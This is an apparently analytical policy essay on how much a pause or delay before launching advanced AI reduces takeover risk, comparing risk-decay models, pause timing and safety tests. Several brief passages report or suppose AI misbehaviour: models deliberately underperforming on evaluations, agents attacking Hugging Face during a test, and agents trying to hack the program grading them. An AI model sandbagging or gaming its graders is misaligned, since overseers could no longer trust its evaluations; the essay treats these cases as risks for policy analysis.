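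### Slower takeoff, measurement and cost

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this automation will speed up gains in AI capabilities. If the speedup is small, takeoff could last well over 18 months, and companies would get more safety research done even without a delay. Gan recalculates his main results for a 36-month takeoff and finds that all but one of his comparisons between rules still favour the same rule.

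Regulators may not be able to tell how much time a rule has gained. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still thinks "pacing" is a better idea than a pause. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop such measurements and adjust the rules as they learn more. It warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on the tests, but expects that auditors could probably catch this.

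Participants on ChinaTalk also ask how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Amodei takes this concern seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Gan's formula for the value of a month leaves out these lost benefits, but he separately estimates what customers would lose. If a company put all its computing power into safety for a year and then resumed development at the original pace, its customers would lose 51 percent of the value of AI services over the first two years and 4.7 percent over five years. He does not convert these losses into risk, and he ignores the chance that a catastrophe would end the services.

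By the earlier count, a successful launch one year sooner could save at most 62 million lives. If an AI takeover would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 35 percentage points would prevent 2.9 billion expected deaths, and lowering it by 3.1 points would prevent about 250 million. The delay would cause more deaths than it prevents only if it lowered the risk by less than about three quarters of a point, which would require a much lower initial risk or much slower research.

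### Whether one year is enough

Other critics think the proposals ask for too little. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that competent management and moderate caution can achieve this. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI help.

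Gan's formula supports their doubts, even with the high learning rate he fits to the August example. If research continued at this rate through a longer pause at the start of takeoff, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 40 percent after one year, 18 percent after two, 8.5 percent after three and 3.4 percent after five. Most of the remaining 3.4 percent is the danger from AI models already in use during the pause, which further waiting would not reduce.

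Amodei's proposed waiting periods would achieve much less. If each month they gained were as effective as a month of Gan's pause, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lower the risk from 75 percent to between 60 and 64 percent. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would lower it to about 72 percent if every leading company observed it.

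## How fast, and along what curve, research lowers risk

Each year, research removes 5 percent of the risk in the running example and about 64 percent of later hazard at Gan's fitted rate. Faster research makes a year's delay worth more if the launch is due today. If the launch is planned for years from now, whether it does so depends on which risk the estimate starts from.

### Risk today or risk at launch

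Suppose the launch is ten years away and someone puts the risk at 20 percent. They may mean that the launch, when it comes, will carry a 20 percent risk. The figure then already allows for ten years of research, and an eleventh year removes 0.20 × g. Or they may mean that a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. By the earlier formula, the eleventh year then removes

0.20 × (1 − g)^10 × g.

| Annual decay rate, g | Gain if the risk will be 20% at the planned launch | Gain if the risk is 20% today | Risk left after ten years, if it is 20% today |
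|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.18 points | 18.1% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.60 | 12.0% |
| 9% | 1.8 | 0.70 | 7.8% |
| 30% | 6.0 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 0.02% |

In the second column, faster research always makes the year more valuable. In the third, the gain rises and then falls, because fast research leaves the extra year almost nothing to do. To find the peak for a launch in T years, differentiate (1 − g)^T g with respect to g:

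(1 − g)^(T−1) [1 − (T + 1)g] = 0, so g = 1/(T + 1).

The peak is at 50 percent a year for a launch next year, 1/11 (about 9 percent) for a launch in ten years, and just under 5 percent for a launch in twenty years.

The peak also limits how much a delay can reduce risk. If today's risk is 20 percent and research proceeds at a constant rate, delaying a launch from year ten to year eleven removes at most 0.70 percentage points of risk, whatever the rate. The limit for a one-year delay is 1.34 points if the launch is planned for year five and 0.36 points if it is planned for year twenty.

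Two people can therefore agree that the delay is worth little for opposite reasons. One thinks research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, so another year hardly helps. The other thinks it removes 30 percent a year, so little risk will remain by the planned launch date. If the launch were due today, the second person would value the delay thirty times as much as the first.

Published estimates of AI risk include both kinds of figure. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent for this century already allows for the large safety effort he expects. McAleese guesses 50 percent for a superintelligent AI built in 2022, with little safety work behind it. Subtracting the effect of decades of research from Ord's figure would count that research twice. In the running example, the same mistake reduces the estimated gain from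 1 point to 0.6.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing through takeoff and finds that the value of a month's delay, again measured in cumulative hazard, similarly rises and then falls as the companies learn faster from safety research. If they learned nothing, the value would be negative, because slower development would only prolong their use of dangerous models. With faster learning, each month removes a larger share of the hazard ahead, but the earlier months leave less hazard to remove.

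The value of a month's delay peaks at a lower learning rate when development is slow. Racing companies finish takeoff in 18 months, and by then their safety research has cut the hazard to 21 percent of its level without any safety knowledge. Under the shared speed limit that would best serve their joint interests, takeoff lasts 69 months, and the same learning rate cuts the hazard to 0.3 percent of that level. At this slower pace, learning 10 percent faster lowers the value of a month's delay by a third, compared with 2 percent at the racing pace.

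In the earlier table of learning rates, the risk at full speed was fixed at 75 percent, so faster learning could only make a pause more valuable. Gan also varies the learning rate while keeping the models' underlying danger fixed. In that case, faster learning lowers the risk at full speed too.

| Learning rate | Risk at full speed | Risk after a one-year pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the fitted rate | 85.7% | 60.0% | 25.7 points |
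| Fitted rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 points |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 25.1% | 37.9 points |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 15.3% | 35.8 points |
| Twice | 31.6% | 5.8% | 25.8 points |

At twice the fitted rate, the pause lowers risk by 26 percentage points here, compared with 58 in the earlier table. Someone who is confident that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75 percent risk, but unsure how fast companies learn, would use the 58-point figure. The 26-point figure is for someone who is confident about how dangerous the models are and thinks companies may learn faster than Gan assumes.

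Companies may also respond to faster learning by taking more risk. At 1.25 times the fitted rate, Gan's racing companies raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so their risk falls only to 66 percent instead of 63.

### Five percent of what

A claim that research lowers risk by 5 percent a year is still ambiguous, because the 5 percent could apply to different measures of risk. In the running example, it applies to the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's models, such reductions apply to the cumulative hazard. The 5 percent could also apply to the odds, the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it.

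At a risk of 75 percent, the three readings of a 5 percent cut give different results. Cutting the probability lowers the risk by 3.75 points, to 71.25 percent. Cutting the cumulative hazard, from 1.386 to 1.317, lowers the risk to 73.2 percent. Cutting the odds, from 3:1 to 2.85:1, lowers it to 74.0 percent.

| Risk before | Probability falls by 5% | Hazard falls by 5% | Odds fall by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
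| 5% | 0.25 points | 0.24 points | 0.24 points |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The choice of curve hardly matters when the risk is low. In the running example, even the smallest reduction in risk, 0.81 percentage points, is more than the 0.75 points at which the expected lives saved equal the deaths during a year of waiting. But when the risk is 95 percent, the largest reduction is nineteen times the smallest.

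The choice of measure also determines which technologies gain most from a year of research. If research cuts the probability by a fixed share, the most dangerous technologies gain most. If it cuts the hazard by a fixed share, the gain is largest at a risk of about 63 percent, and if it cuts the odds by a fixed share, the gain is largest at 50 percent. Above those levels, more dangerous technologies gain less.

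Each reading fits a different kind of danger. The probability of catastrophe falls by 5 percent if researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a complete fix, or if a catastrophe must pass through several stages and research makes one of them 5 percent less likely. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, discusses a model of the second kind by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others, in which a disaster must begin, spread and then reach everyone. The chance of extinction is the product of the three probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction.

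The hazard is a better measure when a technology could fail in many independent ways. Two independent dangers of 50 percent each create a total risk of 75 percent. Halving both lowers the total to 44 percent rather than 37.5 percent, half the original risk, because preventing only one danger doesn't avert disaster in cases where both would have struck.

If each unit of research cuts the odds of disaster by the same proportion, lowering the risk from 99 percent to 98 takes as much work as lowering it from 2 percent to 1. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, but Howes notes that they do so mainly for mathematical convenience, which is no reason to think that safety research lowers risk this way.

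Howes also doubts that all halvings of risk are equally valuable. For a single launch, halving a 50 percent risk removes fifty times as much risk as halving a 1 percent risk. But if a risk p recurs every year, humanity can expect to last 1/p years, so halving a yearly risk of 50 percent adds two years and halving one of 1 percent adds a hundred. He would like a scale on which every step justified the same spending, but he is not sure one exists.

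Gan's monthly figures should be read with similar care. At the racing pace, he values a month at 8.3 percent, meaning it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. That lowers a 75 percent risk by only about 2 percentage points.

### Curves that share a first year

People who agree that the first year of research lowers the risk from 20 to 19 percent may still disagree about how much it lowers the risk in later years. The table compares five curves that all start with that drop.

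| How the risk falls | Risk after 10 years | Gain from the 11th year | Risk after 20 years | Gain from the 21st year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 10.0% | 1.00 points | 0% | 0 points |
| By 5% of what remains | 12.0% | 0.60 | 7.2% | 0.36 |
| Unknown difficulty, with an upper limit | 12.7% | 0.51 | 8.5% | 0.34 |
| Unknown difficulty, with no upper limit | 13.8% | 0.36 | 11.1% | 0.19 |
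| Towards a floor of 10% | 13.5% | 0.35 | 11.2% | 0.12 |

The choice of curve doesn't affect the value of a one-year delay if the launch is due now, but if the launch is ten years away, the delay is almost three times as valuable under the straight line as under the curve with a floor.

McAleese models the decline in risk as a straight line. He guesses that each year of research would lower AI risk by about one percentage point from the initial 50%, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve. He expects diminishing returns, as researchers solve the easiest problems first. But he also expects more people to join the field, and their work to become more relevant as AI systems come to resemble the first superintelligent ones. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

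One reader found it very hard to believe that going from 50 to 49 percent would take about as long as going from 2 to 1, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The first step removes a fiftieth of the risk and the second removes half. If research removed a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, going from 2 to 1 percent would take 34 years, and after fifty years the risk would have fallen from 50 percent to 18 instead of zero. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated diminishing returns.

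He also argues that progress, though uneven, is linear on average. But the value of a one-year delay depends on how fast the risk is falling around the launch date, so the average is of little use for estimating it. A field that solves most of its problems in the first decade and few in the fourth can have the same average rate as one that does the opposite.

The shape of the curve matters less for McAleese's question of whether delay lowers the total risk to humanity's survival. He considers an estimate within a factor of ten good enough because the other risks are much smaller. For example, he cites Ord's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. Even if a year of research removed only 0.1 percentage points of risk, that would be a hundred times as much.

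A risk curve has a floor when research cannot remove some of the technology's danger. In the table, 10 of the initial 20 points are permanent, and research removes 10 percent of the rest each year. All future research is therefore worth 10 points instead of 20, although the first year looks the same. Gan's takeoff model has this kind of floor because AI models already in use remain dangerous during a pause.

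### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

People can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well, because it means repeating a known task. Nobody can say even roughly how much work it would take to prove the Goldbach conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, or to describe human values precisely. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* proposes a simple way to estimate the returns from working on such problems.

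The model assumes that a problem needs a certain amount of effort, D, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. If it could lie anywhere between x and y, and each doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to bring success, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is

ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

Success is thus as likely to come between one and two years of effort as between ten and twenty. Estimated from the start, the chance of success in any one year is roughly proportional to 1/z, where z is the effort already spent.

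For the third curve in the table, suppose researchers have worked for ten years without success and the problem needs at most 67 years of work at the same pace. Their chance of success in the next year is ln(11/10)/ln(67/10), or 5 percent. If success would remove all the danger, the year is worth one point. Ten years later, when total effort has doubled, a year is worth about half as much.

The value of an additional year of research declines faster in a young field. If the next year is worth one point, a year of research a decade later would be worth 0.20 points in a field where researchers have worked for two years so far, and 0.80 points in one where they have worked for forty. The value of a distant year therefore depends on how long researchers have already worked, even when everyone agrees on the value of the next one.

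These are averages as seen from today. In this model the actual risk stays at 20 percent until researchers solve the problem, and then drops to zero. If they haven't solved it after ten more years, they have about a 4 percent chance of solving it in the following year, so a one-year delay at that point is worth 0.80 points. The 0.51 points in the table is lower because it includes a 36 percent chance that they will have solved the problem by then, in which case the delay removes no risk. The lower figure applies when setting a fixed date today, and the higher one when deciding in ten years with the problem still unsolved.

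The fourth curve comes from a Pareto distribution of difficulty, which has no upper limit and which the Global Priorities Project suggests for near-total ignorance of how hard a problem is. After an effort z without success, the chance that one more unit of effort will succeed is α/z, where α is a constant that depends on how hard such problems tend to be. If ten years of work have already been done, matching the first year's 5 percent requires an α of about 0.54. The risk then falls much more slowly, because each failure suggests the problem is harder than people thought.

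Both versions assume that a solution exists. If there is only an even chance that it does, the work is worth half as much. Each year of failure also makes it less likely that a solution exists, which further lowers the value of later years. The model fits less well when people know something about how hard the problem is. If researchers have a slow method that is certain to work after a known amount of effort, the last year of work may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

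In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt extends logarithmic returns from a single problem to a whole field of research. Logarithmic returns could also justify McAleese's straight line. If every doubling of total effort removes the same number of points, the risk falls in a straight line as long as effort keeps doubling at regular intervals. Suppose a solution could take up to a thousand times the effort spent so far. To remove one point a year from an initial 20, total effort would then have to double every two years for twenty years. The reader who demanded exponential growth was therefore right that a straight line requires it, at least under this model.

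Returns may also diminish more slowly. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model. But for grants to the charities that GiveWell recommends, it used a curve on which doubling total spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23 percent, compared with 50 percent under logarithmic returns. If safety research followed that curve, the eleventh year in the example would be worth about 0.78 points instead of 0.51. However, charitable giving is so different from safety research that it provides little evidence about which curve fits the research.

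### Not knowing the rate

When the rate at which research lowers risk is uncertain, the expected risk after several years is higher than the average rate would imply. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that research removes 20 percent of the remaining risk every year, and a 50 percent chance that it never removes any. In the first year, the expected risk falls by 10 percent, as it would at a known rate of 10 percent. After ten years, the known rate would leave 35 percent of the original risk. The uncertain rate would leave either 11 percent or all of it, an average of 55 percent.

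If research is equally likely to cut the remaining risk by 20 percent a year or not at all, the expected risk after ten years is 55 percent of today's. A certain cut of 5.7 percent a year would leave the same amount. If the risk today is 20 percent, an eleventh year of research lowers the expected risk by 0.21 percentage points under the uncertain rate, compared with 0.70 under a certain rate of 10 percent. The reduction is smaller under the uncertain rate because little risk remains by then if research works, and the extra year removes none if it doesn't.

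Uncertainty about the rate r can produce the same curves as the assumptions in the last two sections. A 50% chance that research is useless has the same effect on expected risk as a floor at half the original level. And if someone's beliefs about r follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for an uncertain positive number, their expected risk follows exactly the Pareto curve for a problem of unknown difficulty.

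Two people who disagree about g should therefore average their estimates of the gain from delay, not their values of g. For a launch in ten years, someone who thinks g is 1 percent values the delay at 0.18 points, and someone who thinks g is 30 percent values it at 0.17 points. If they average their values of g to get 15.5 percent, the formula gives a gain of 0.58 points, more than three times either estimate.

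In one version of his model, Bostrom treats seven values for the initial risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Their average is 50 percent. If research removes the same share of the risk in every case, the expected risk at any fixed launch date is the same as if the initial risk were known to be 50 percent.

Bostrom's model also includes safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so people can launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they are too crude to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They give people information about the level of risk, while Bostrom assumes that people already know how fast research lowers it.

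Learning how fast research lowers risk could also be valuable. Suppose a launch due now carries a 20 percent risk, and research is equally likely to remove none of that risk or 20 percent of what remains each year. On Bostrom's figures for lifespans before and after a successful launch, waiting a year and then launching regardless gains each person only about 0.6 expected years. But if the year shows whether research works, people can launch at the end of it if research doesn't work, and wait another 2.2 years if it does. The delay is then worth about 11 expected years per person.

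This calculation optimistically assumes that a single year would settle the question. Researchers may not know how many problems remain, even though they can count the ones they have solved. A year without visible progress could mean that research is useless or that a breakthrough is close.

### Which assumptions matter most

The last table changes one assumption of the running example at a time. For an immediate launch, the decay rate matters most. Raising it from 1 to 30 percent increases the gain thirtyfold, while the shape of the curve makes no difference. For a launch in ten years, changing the rate can raise the gain only slightly but can reduce it to almost nothing. The shape of the curve and uncertainty about the rate then matter much more than for an immediate launch. The choice between probability, hazard and odds has little effect in either case, but it would matter a lot if the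 initial risk were 75 percent.

| Assumption | Gain from a one-year delay, launch due now | Gain from a one-year delay, launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Running example: 20% risk today, falling by 5% a year | 1.00 points | 0.60 points |
| Decay rate of 1% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Decay rate of 30% | 6.00 | 0.17 |
| Decay rate of 50% | 10.00 | 0.01 |
| Initial risk of 5% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Initial risk of 75% | 3.75 | 2.25 |
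| Risk of 20% at the planned launch instead of today | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hazard falls by 5% instead of probability | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Odds fall by 5% instead of probability | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Risk falls in a straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unknown difficulty, with no upper limit | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Even odds of a 0% and a 10% decay rate | 1.00 | 0.35 |

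## Whether an early or a late year buys more safety

The curves so far fall over time regardless of what researchers have available to study. But researchers may learn far less from a year with only weak precursors of a dangerous system than from a year with the system itself. If so, the value of a one-year delay depends on whether it comes before or after the system exists.

### Studying the finished system

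Bostrom splits the time before a launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and the launch. In Phase 1, researchers can work on theory and on weaker systems, but they don't yet know which algorithms will make AGI possible, so he assumes moderate progress. In Phase 2, they can probe the real system under controlled conditions, modify it and use it to speed up their own research. He expects a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns once they have made the easiest improvements.

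In his scenarios, he assumes that research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

If the running example's risk of 20 percent falls by 5 percent a year, it will be 12 percent when the system is ready in ten years. The table shows how much risk one more year would remove at the lower of the two five-year rates.

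| When the extra year comes | Share of the remaining risk removed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system is ready | 5% | 0.6 points |
| First year of the pause | 43% | 5.2 points |
| Second year of the pause | 12% | 0.8 points |
| Third year of the pause | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Eighth year of the pause | 2% | 0.1 points |

The first year of the pause removes more than eight times as much risk as another year of Phase 1, which is enough to reverse the earlier result for people now alive. By Bostrom's simplest count of life-years, each person alive when the system is ready would lose about 21 expected years from a one-year delay at the steady rate of 5 percent, but would gain about 41 from the same delay during the burst.

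The value of an added year also depends on how long the developers would have waited without it. If they would have spent the first 3.6 months testing the system anyway, a rule that adds a year gains only the slower progress that follows, which removes 25 percent of the remaining risk, or 2.1 points. An eighth year added to a seven-year pause is worth less than a year of Phase 1.

### Short pauses and faster development

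The next table gives the best pause length in several of Bostrom's scenarios. These include a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good after a successful launch, and a diminishing value of extra years. In Phase 1, research removes 5 percent of the risk each year.

| Time until the system is ready | Risk today of 5% | Risk today of 20% | Risk today of 50% | Risk today of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
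| Ready now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Two pause lengths recur in the table because the assumed rate of research drops after 3.6 months and again after 1.3 years, which makes further waiting abruptly less valuable. Someone who expected the burst of research to last two years would get longer pauses from the same model, so the table is not independent evidence that a few months are enough.

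A pause somewhat longer than the best one loses little of the benefit. In the running example with ten years of Phase 1, the best pause is 3.6 months, but pausing for a full year still gives about four fifths of the benefit that the best pause has over an immediate launch.

Changes in the death rate also have a limited effect. If the rate doubled once the system existed, perhaps because AI had helped people make new weapons, the best pause in the five-year case would shrink from 9.4 to 3.6 months. If better medicine cut the death rate to one in 1,400 a year, the pause would only grow to 1.3 years, since the fastest progress would be over by then and people would still discount the future.

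Bostrom then considers the case where people can also shorten Phase 1. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best plan is to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, whether the system would otherwise have taken five, ten or twenty years. If the risk is 80 percent, the best launch date is 7.2 years from now in all three cases. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, because it depends on technical difficulty and competitive investment. But company leaders or governments might be able to choose a pause at the end.

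In the ten-year case, skipping Phase 1 means launching after 1.3 years at a 10.5 percent risk instead of after 10.3 years at an 8.3 percent risk. Bostrom accepts the higher risk because, under the constant death rate he assumes, a fifth of the people now alive would die in the extra nine years. At today's actual rate, about 7 percent would die, which makes the case for speed much weaker.

The advice to hurry also depends on counting only people now alive. On the impersonal view, which counts future people too, Binder's rule applied to the same schedule recommends a pause of about seven and a half years if the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year. Cutting a year from Phase 1 would then raise the risk at launch by a quarter of a percentage point to avoid a tenth of a point of background risk. A late pause is valuable on both views, but faster development before it is valuable only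 on the view that counts people now alive.

### Work that has to start early

Bostrom assumes that the burst is equally strong however long Phase 1 lasts. That may be wrong if researchers need those years to train, build tools and work out which questions to ask. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord examines when a given amount of work does the most good, and several of his points are relevant to this assumption.

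Ord's main reason for doing research later is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends a decade on a specific danger may find that another danger was more serious, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thinks specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

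Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training done early is useful for more years. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Ord thinks work of this kind could plausibly be worth ten times as much now as later.

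Some research also has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so adding more people in the last year cannot fully replace work in earlier years. Ord is least certain about this factor. The examples he knows from business take a couple of years at most, and he doesn't know how much earlier safety research would have to start.

Ord asks when to do safety work within a fixed amount of time, whereas a delay adds time. His argument still points to an advantage of early delay that Bostrom's schedule leaves out. If the field is growing, an extra year before the system exists means that more and better-trained researchers will be ready to study it. An extra year at the end comes too late to strengthen the start of the burst.

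By the same reasoning, skipping Phase 1 is harmful. In the ten-year case, suppose researchers who lost those ten years learned at half the assumed rate during the pause. After 1.3 years, the risk would be 14.5 percent instead of 10.5 percent.

In 2014, Ord used a survey of experts to estimate that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He therefore recommended building up people and resources first and moving to specialist technical work in later decades. He made an exception for early technical research that shows whether a danger is credible or wins academic support for the field. For people who expect dangerous systems within a few years, his argument now supports direct research much more strongly than it did in 2014.

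### Waiting beside a dangerous system

Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff supports an early pause for a different reason. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. Protection is therefore needed most near the end, but the research that provides it has to be done before then.

A one-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. This benefit shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and from month 15.9 a pause raises the hazard, because it extends the time a very dangerous model is in use and new knowledge has less danger left to prevent. If the company moves its research computing power into safety, a one-month pause at the start lowers the hazard by 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all computing power serves customers, pausing helps only until month 14.8.

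Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions partly because they mean different things by a late pause. Bostrom assumes that all of the technology's danger comes at launch, so a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. In Gan's analysis, the models stay in use throughout the pause, and the last one contributes a hazard of about 0.6 a month even if development stops.

In the running example with ten years of Phase 1, research during the first 3.6 months of Bostrom's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 a month. A late pause is therefore worthwhile only if holding and studying the system adds less than that to the hazard each month, before counting deaths from other causes.

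A locked-down prototype should be safer than a model serving millions of customers, but it can still do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Christiano's worry about theft applies throughout a late pause. A rival could also catch up while the developer waits. The case for a late year therefore depends on good security as well as fast learning.

### The best date for a year-long pause

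Gan also allows that research may improve as AI does. He compares two start dates for a twelve-month pause. The later date is better if the extra protection it gives afterwards is greater than the protection lost between the two dates plus any extra danger from pausing with a stronger model.

Later research can provide more protection for two reasons. Stronger models may make each month of research more productive, and lessons learned from them may remain more useful because AI will change less between the pause and the end of takeoff. The table shows what happens in Gan's scenario when he varies both factors. In every case, the risk without a pause is 75 percent, and the company moves its research computing power into safety for the year.

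| Research productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
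| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes much difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. In Gan's scenario, AI has covered 18 percent of the capability range by month 9.2, so research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start. But less of the knowledge gained in a pause at that point fades before the end. A pause at the start leaves the final model with 33 percent of the hazard it would have had without the pause, compared with 21 percent for a pause at month 9.2. Waiting loses little protection, because only about 6 percent of the full-speed hazard comes before that month.

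Even in this case, pausing on the best date lowers the risk by only 3.1 points more than pausing at once, while having the pause at all lowers it by more than 44 points. A regulator who waits for the best month and misses it by half a year could lose far more safety than the better timing would have gained. This favours an early start unless the regulator can track takeoff closely.

Gan's comparison of several rules across ten versions of his safety technology supports the same conclusion. A pause that moves research computing power into safety lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points. Making companies use older models for AI research delays development mostly towards the end, and its effect ranges from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall. Late delay does well if research becomes more productive as AI or computing power grows. It also does well if the danger continues after takeoff, because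 knowledge gained at the end then helps reduce the later danger.

A legal limit on monthly risk can force a pause to start later. Suppose research becomes three times as productive, half of early knowledge fades, and the hazard may never exceed 0.15 a month. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. An earlier pause would leave the final models too dangerous, and a later one would start after the hazard had already crossed the limit. The best permitted pause lowers the risk by 43.2 points. An immediate pause would lower it more but would break the limit later on. Under the stricter limit of 0.0492 a month that Gan uses for his main results, no twelve-month pause of this kind complies, whenever it starts.

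### A fixed year or a pause that ends on a test

A one-year pause may be too long if the system proves safe and too short if it doesn't. The AI Futures Project's Plan A instead makes the length of its pause depend on whether alignment is solved. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan stops development in the mid-2030s, when AI surpasses top human experts, and lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. They write that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, which is roughly the length of Bostrom's shortest burst.

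The drawback of a condition is that nobody knows how long it will take to meet. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down whenever it would exceed the monthly risk limit falls 12 months behind its full-speed schedule if safety research works at the fitted rate, 25 months at half that rate, and 52 months at a quarter of it. With a fixed one-year delay, the uncertainty is instead about how much risk remains.

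Bostrom's safety tests illustrate what such a condition could achieve. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. People initially consider his seven risk levels equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent. With no Phase 1 and the slower of his schedules, the tests come after about two, seven and twenty months.

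A system that started with a 95 percent risk has a 5 percent chance of passing all three tests. The chance is 66 percent for a system that started at 20 percent and 91 percent for one that started at 5 percent. Three passes therefore reduce the chance that the system started with a risk of 80 percent or more from 43 percent to 6 percent, but they are weak evidence about whether it started at 5 or 20 percent.

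Without any test results, the expected risk after twenty months would be 25.6 percent. Passing three tests lowers it to 8.5 percent. People who would accept a risk of 10 percent but not 25 could launch after the third pass, and they would have good reason to keep waiting if the system had failed.

Bostrom compares the best fixed pause with the best policy that responds to test results. The table shows his averages for scenarios in which research removes 5 percent of the risk each year during Phase 1.

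| Length of Phase 1 | Pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 5 years | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 10 years | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 20 years | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |

Tests can lengthen or shorten the average pause, but they mainly change which systems wait. In the five-year case, a system with an initial risk of 20 percent waits 1.7 years on average, and one with an initial risk of 95 percent waits 5.3 years. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. He attributes these small gains partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive, and notes that researchers might also learn from real tests what to fix.

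The model also assumes that dangerous systems cannot cheat. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them, and a system that succeeded would pass however dangerous it was. If every system with an initial risk of 80 percent or more could hack the grader, three passes would raise the expected risk from 25.6 to 27 percent, so launching after three passes would be no safer than launching on a fixed date.

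## What else changes during the year

The running example credits a one-year delay with twelve extra months of safety research before launch. A calendar year can yield much less. A rival may launch first, companies may move computing power away from safety, or developers may work faster afterwards and win back the lost time. The nominal delay is the length of the wait that a rule or a company sets. The effective delay is the safety research that the wait adds before launch, counted in years at the usual pace. With an effective delay of e years, the risk at launch falls by

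p0 [1 − (1 − g)^e].

In the running example, a one-year delay that adds only six months of safety research lowers the risk by 0.51 points instead of 1. The deaths during the year and the delay in benefits stay the same, and waiting can also create new dangers.

### More time at each level of danger

If a technology arrives through many advances, slowing it down means spending more time at each stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for this by separating the risk that builds up with time from the risk of each advance. Suppose a technology passes through ten levels of capability and spends a month at each. The systems in use carry a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, and each advance carries a hazard of 1 percent. The ten months add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and the ten advances add 0.10, so the probability of catastrophe is 14 percent. At half the speed, the ten advances still add 0.10,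 but they take twenty months, which also add 0.10, so the probability rises to 18 percent.

Gan writes the same account for a capability F that rises continuously from 0 to 1 at speed v(F):

H = ∫ h(F)/v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here h is the state hazard per month at a given level, and k is the step hazard per unit of progress. Speed appears only in the first term, so slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

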